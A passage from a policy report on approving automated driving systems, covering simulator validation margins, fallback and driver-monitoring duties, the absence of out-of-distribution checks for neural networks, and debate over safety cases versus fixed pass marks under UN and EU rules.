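| 15 m/s | 20.1 m | 20.9 m | 0.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.0 m | 34.4 m | 1.4 m |

The simulator is accurate enough at 10 and 15 metres per second but not at 20. The real van reacts slightly later and brakes slightly less hard than the simulated one, and the resulting error grows with speed. The manufacturer can correct the model and validate it again with new tests, or use the simulator only up to 15 metres per second. If the manufacturer instead raised the permitted error to 1.5 metres after seeing the results, the comparison would no longer test whether the simulator is accurate enough.

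### Uncertainty and confirmatory tests

The real van's stopping distance varies from one stop to the next. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 metres at 15 metres per second. The manufacturer can add two standard deviations to the average difference of 0.8 metres, which gives a safety margin of 1.4 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 98 percent of real stops will fall within that margin. The original test had 4.9 metres to spare, so it still passes.

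The margin matters more when the pedestrian steps out 21 metres ahead. The simulated van stops 0.9 metres short, which looks like a pass. The real van needs 20.9 metres on average and would hit the pedestrian in more than a third of attempts. With the margin, the manufacturer can't count this run as a pass.

Ten runs per speed are enough to reveal a consistent difference, but too few to learn much about a failure that happens once in a thousand stops. They also cover only one dummy, one road surface and one load. The manufacturer has to run a separate comparison for a fully loaded van on a wet road, or limit its claims to dry roads and light loads.

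The final credibility assessment brings this evidence together and asks whether the complete toolchain is good enough for the claims that depend on it.

The authority can then repeat part of the work. It might have the dummy step out 23 metres ahead, a distance the manufacturer didn't use when adjusting the simulator. The simulation predicts that the van will stop with 2.9 metres to spare. If the real van stops with about 2.1 metres to spare, the prediction is within the agreed limit. If the van hits the dummy because the camera didn't recognise it, the braking model may still be right, but the test has exposed a failure that this simulator can't reproduce.

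It is uncertain how often authorities will run confirmatory tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies in the United States, pointed out in its comments to NHTSA that the draft GTR made these tests optional for each country and did not define precisely which scenarios to test. The Alliance also worried that authorities would duplicate the manufacturer's tests. Some duplication is useful to an assessor, because a manufacturer that knows every test in advance can tune its system to pass them.

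### What the car has to monitor

The rules also require the car to respond to some problems while driving, and the required response depends on whether a person is supervising.

| Problem | Automated driving system | Driver control assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions exceed the design limits | respond safely, for example by slowing down or stopping | stop assisting |
| A sensor or other part fails | follow a fallback strategy, with a safe stop if necessary | respond in a fail-safe way |
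| The person doesn't respond | at level 3, bring the vehicle to a safe stop | warn the driver, then stop |
| Input is unfamiliar to a neural network | no specific check | no specific check |

The EU regulation's term for a safe stop is "minimal risk manoeuvre". The regulation also allows milder responses, such as a lower maximum speed or help from a remote operator, who may confirm a manoeuvre but not drive. The manufacturer must describe how its design keeps the vehicle safe during faults and disturbances and outside the operational design domain (ODD).

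Under Regulation No. 171, a driver control assistance system switches to an inactive mode when it detects that it is outside its boundaries. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may fail to recognise some conditions, because the driver remains responsible. The system must therefore monitor the driver by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. Such monitoring would have been useful in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone. But according to the regulation, current monitoring can't directly detect whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about something else.

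Neither the EU regulation nor the UN rules appear to require a check for unfamiliar input to a neural network. The nearest provision is the EU's definition of operational safety, which covers hazards from false or missed detections and from conditions such as fog, rain and low sun. A manufacturer whose detector might miss a pedestrian with an umbrella has to address that risk, but it can use more training data, a second sensor or a lower speed instead of a monitor like SMIRK's autoencoder.

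There are good reasons not to require a monitor. Few have been shown to make a car safer, and a legal duty to install one could cause a lot of ghost braking. But a car can meet every listed duty to respond and still have no way to detect that its network is processing something new. If the umbrella appears on a clear day on an approved road, the car hasn't left its ODD and no part has failed.

The UN rules deal with unusual objects mainly by listing what the car has to handle. A table in one annex includes the behaviour of animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the decision. Engineers know from a list like this to test with dogs, but it can't include an object that nobody has thought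 of.

Regulators have started to discuss rules specifically for AI. In October 2026, Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end driving networks need their own requirements. The decisions of these networks are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover training data, model development, changes and monitoring in use. Authorities would not have to devise AI tests for each product or issue a new approval for every model update, but the manufacturer's own tests would have to catch anything that retraining had made worse in the network or its monitor.

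### Simulation in other rules and ratings

Regulators are also considering simulation for other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a workshop on 7 May 2026 with up to 55 participants. Most wanted to base a common method for virtual testing on the new rules for automated driving systems rather than on the emergency braking rules in Regulation No. 152. They favoured putting the method in a resolution that covers both UN agreements, so that many regulations could refer to the same text. They still had to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills an auditor needs.

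The workshop concluded that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing. For a product like SMIRK, a manufacturer could simulate hundreds of combinations of speed and walking direction and confirm a selection on a track. How much testing this saved would depend on how much validation the authority required, since a manufacturer that needs 200 track tests to validate its simulator may be better off testing the car directly.

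Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars for safety, also uses simulation. Its ratings influence buyers but have no legal force. In its virtual crash tests, manufacturers simulate how occupants move in a side impact, and Euro NCAP compares the simulations with physical tests before relying on them. A credibility assessment follows the same principle, but the crash tests are an easier problem because the simulation has to reproduce seats, belts, airbags and a dummy whose properties engineers know well, rather than everything that might affect how a neural network perceives a street.

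### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

The most disputed feature of the new UN rules is how much they rely on the manufacturer's safety case. An authority could instead set fixed tests, such as requiring a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop for a dummy in nine runs out of ten. Everyone would know the requirement in advance, and two authorities testing the same car should reach the same verdict.

Fixed tests work less well when the systems differ greatly. A car that parks itself at walking pace and a truck that drives on highways at night have different hazards, and a test that suits one may be pointless for the other. A short list of tests also encourages manufacturers to prepare for those tests specifically. This is a particular problem with neural networks, because good results with one test dummy may not carry over to people who look different.

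Regulators lack the knowledge to set good pass marks for a complete ADS. NHTSA acknowledged in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics needed to do so did not yet exist. A safety case lets the manufacturer propose measures that suit its system, and the authority can challenge them.

Regulation No. 171 uses three wordings for its requirements. If a system "shall" do something, it must do so in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which success isn't possible. "Shall be designed to" applies where an assessor can learn more from the design than from a test. Authorities audit the manufacturer's documents, test the car on tracks and public roads, and rely on the manufacturer to monitor cars in use.

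Governments have mostly welcomed the new rules. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands praised them at the June session, and China said it was willing to implement the GTR and develop it further. China had earlier said its national standard was based on the draft but had additional, more detailed provisions. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, told AFP the rules were "not a compromise on safety".

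OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of carmakers and suppliers, also support the safety case approach, which they say keeps safety high while leaving room for innovation. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing in North America, likewise prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the GTR but had many objections to adopting it in the United States. The group argued that nobody can measure a "competent and careful" driver, and that a flat ban on causing collisions does not account for the limits of sensors and brakes. It wanted measurable criteria instead. It also called the rules on simulation far too prescriptive, particularly the requirement to document individual employees' qualifications.

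The Alliance's objection to the undefined driver is reasonable, because a manufacturer that certifies its own cars can't know whether it complies with a standard that nobody can measure. Its objection to the simulation rules is weaker. The Alliance wants assessors to concentrate on whether the simulator's output is credible, but an assessor can't judge that from the output alone. In the example of the van, the simulated gap of 0.9 metres couldn't be relied on once track tests had shown how far off the simulator could be. A regulator could reasonably ask for less detail about staff qualifications, which are less important than such comparisons.

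The Alliance's most serious criticism was its claim that no country had the technical capacity to examine safety cases in the depth the draft required. The draft also set no deadline for decisions and no appeals procedure, and did not specify how often authorities should carry out audits or what qualifications auditors need. The Alliance has an interest in lighter supervision, but a shortage of skilled assessors would be just as worrying for someone who wanted stricter supervision. The shortage could affect every country that recognises approvals under the 1958 Agreement, because a manufacturer could apply to the authority that examines safety cases least thoroughly.

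Access to information is a separate problem. Safety cases reveal how a system works, and manufacturers want to keep that knowledge from competitors and prevent its use against them in court. A carmaker that buys a detector or a complete ADS from a supplier may not have all the information itself. The United Kingdom has begun to consider whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car. Authorities would then not have to assess the same system again for each model, but the British paper warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

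SMIRK shows why access matters under either approach. An authority that checked only the average miss rate or read only a summary of the safety case would not have noticed that the cage was rejecting the construction worker. Setting a separate limit for each kind of pedestrian would have helped only if someone had thought to include construction workers.

Road-user bodies have focused on what happens after approval. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, describes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology. It wants close monitoring of real-world performance and opposes shifting responsibility to the user while the system is driving. The European Transport Safety Council, together with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, has proposed stricter rules for handing control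 back to a person. The system would have to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete, and bring it to a safe stop if the person was not properly engaged in time.

In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions that correspond to no requirement. Two authorities could therefore follow the text and still assess the same car differently. The working party submitted a guidance document in November to make assessments more consistent, and has set up workshops for authorities and manufacturers to compare experience. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft amendments to both sets of rules are due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029, so the first approvals may come well before the corrections.
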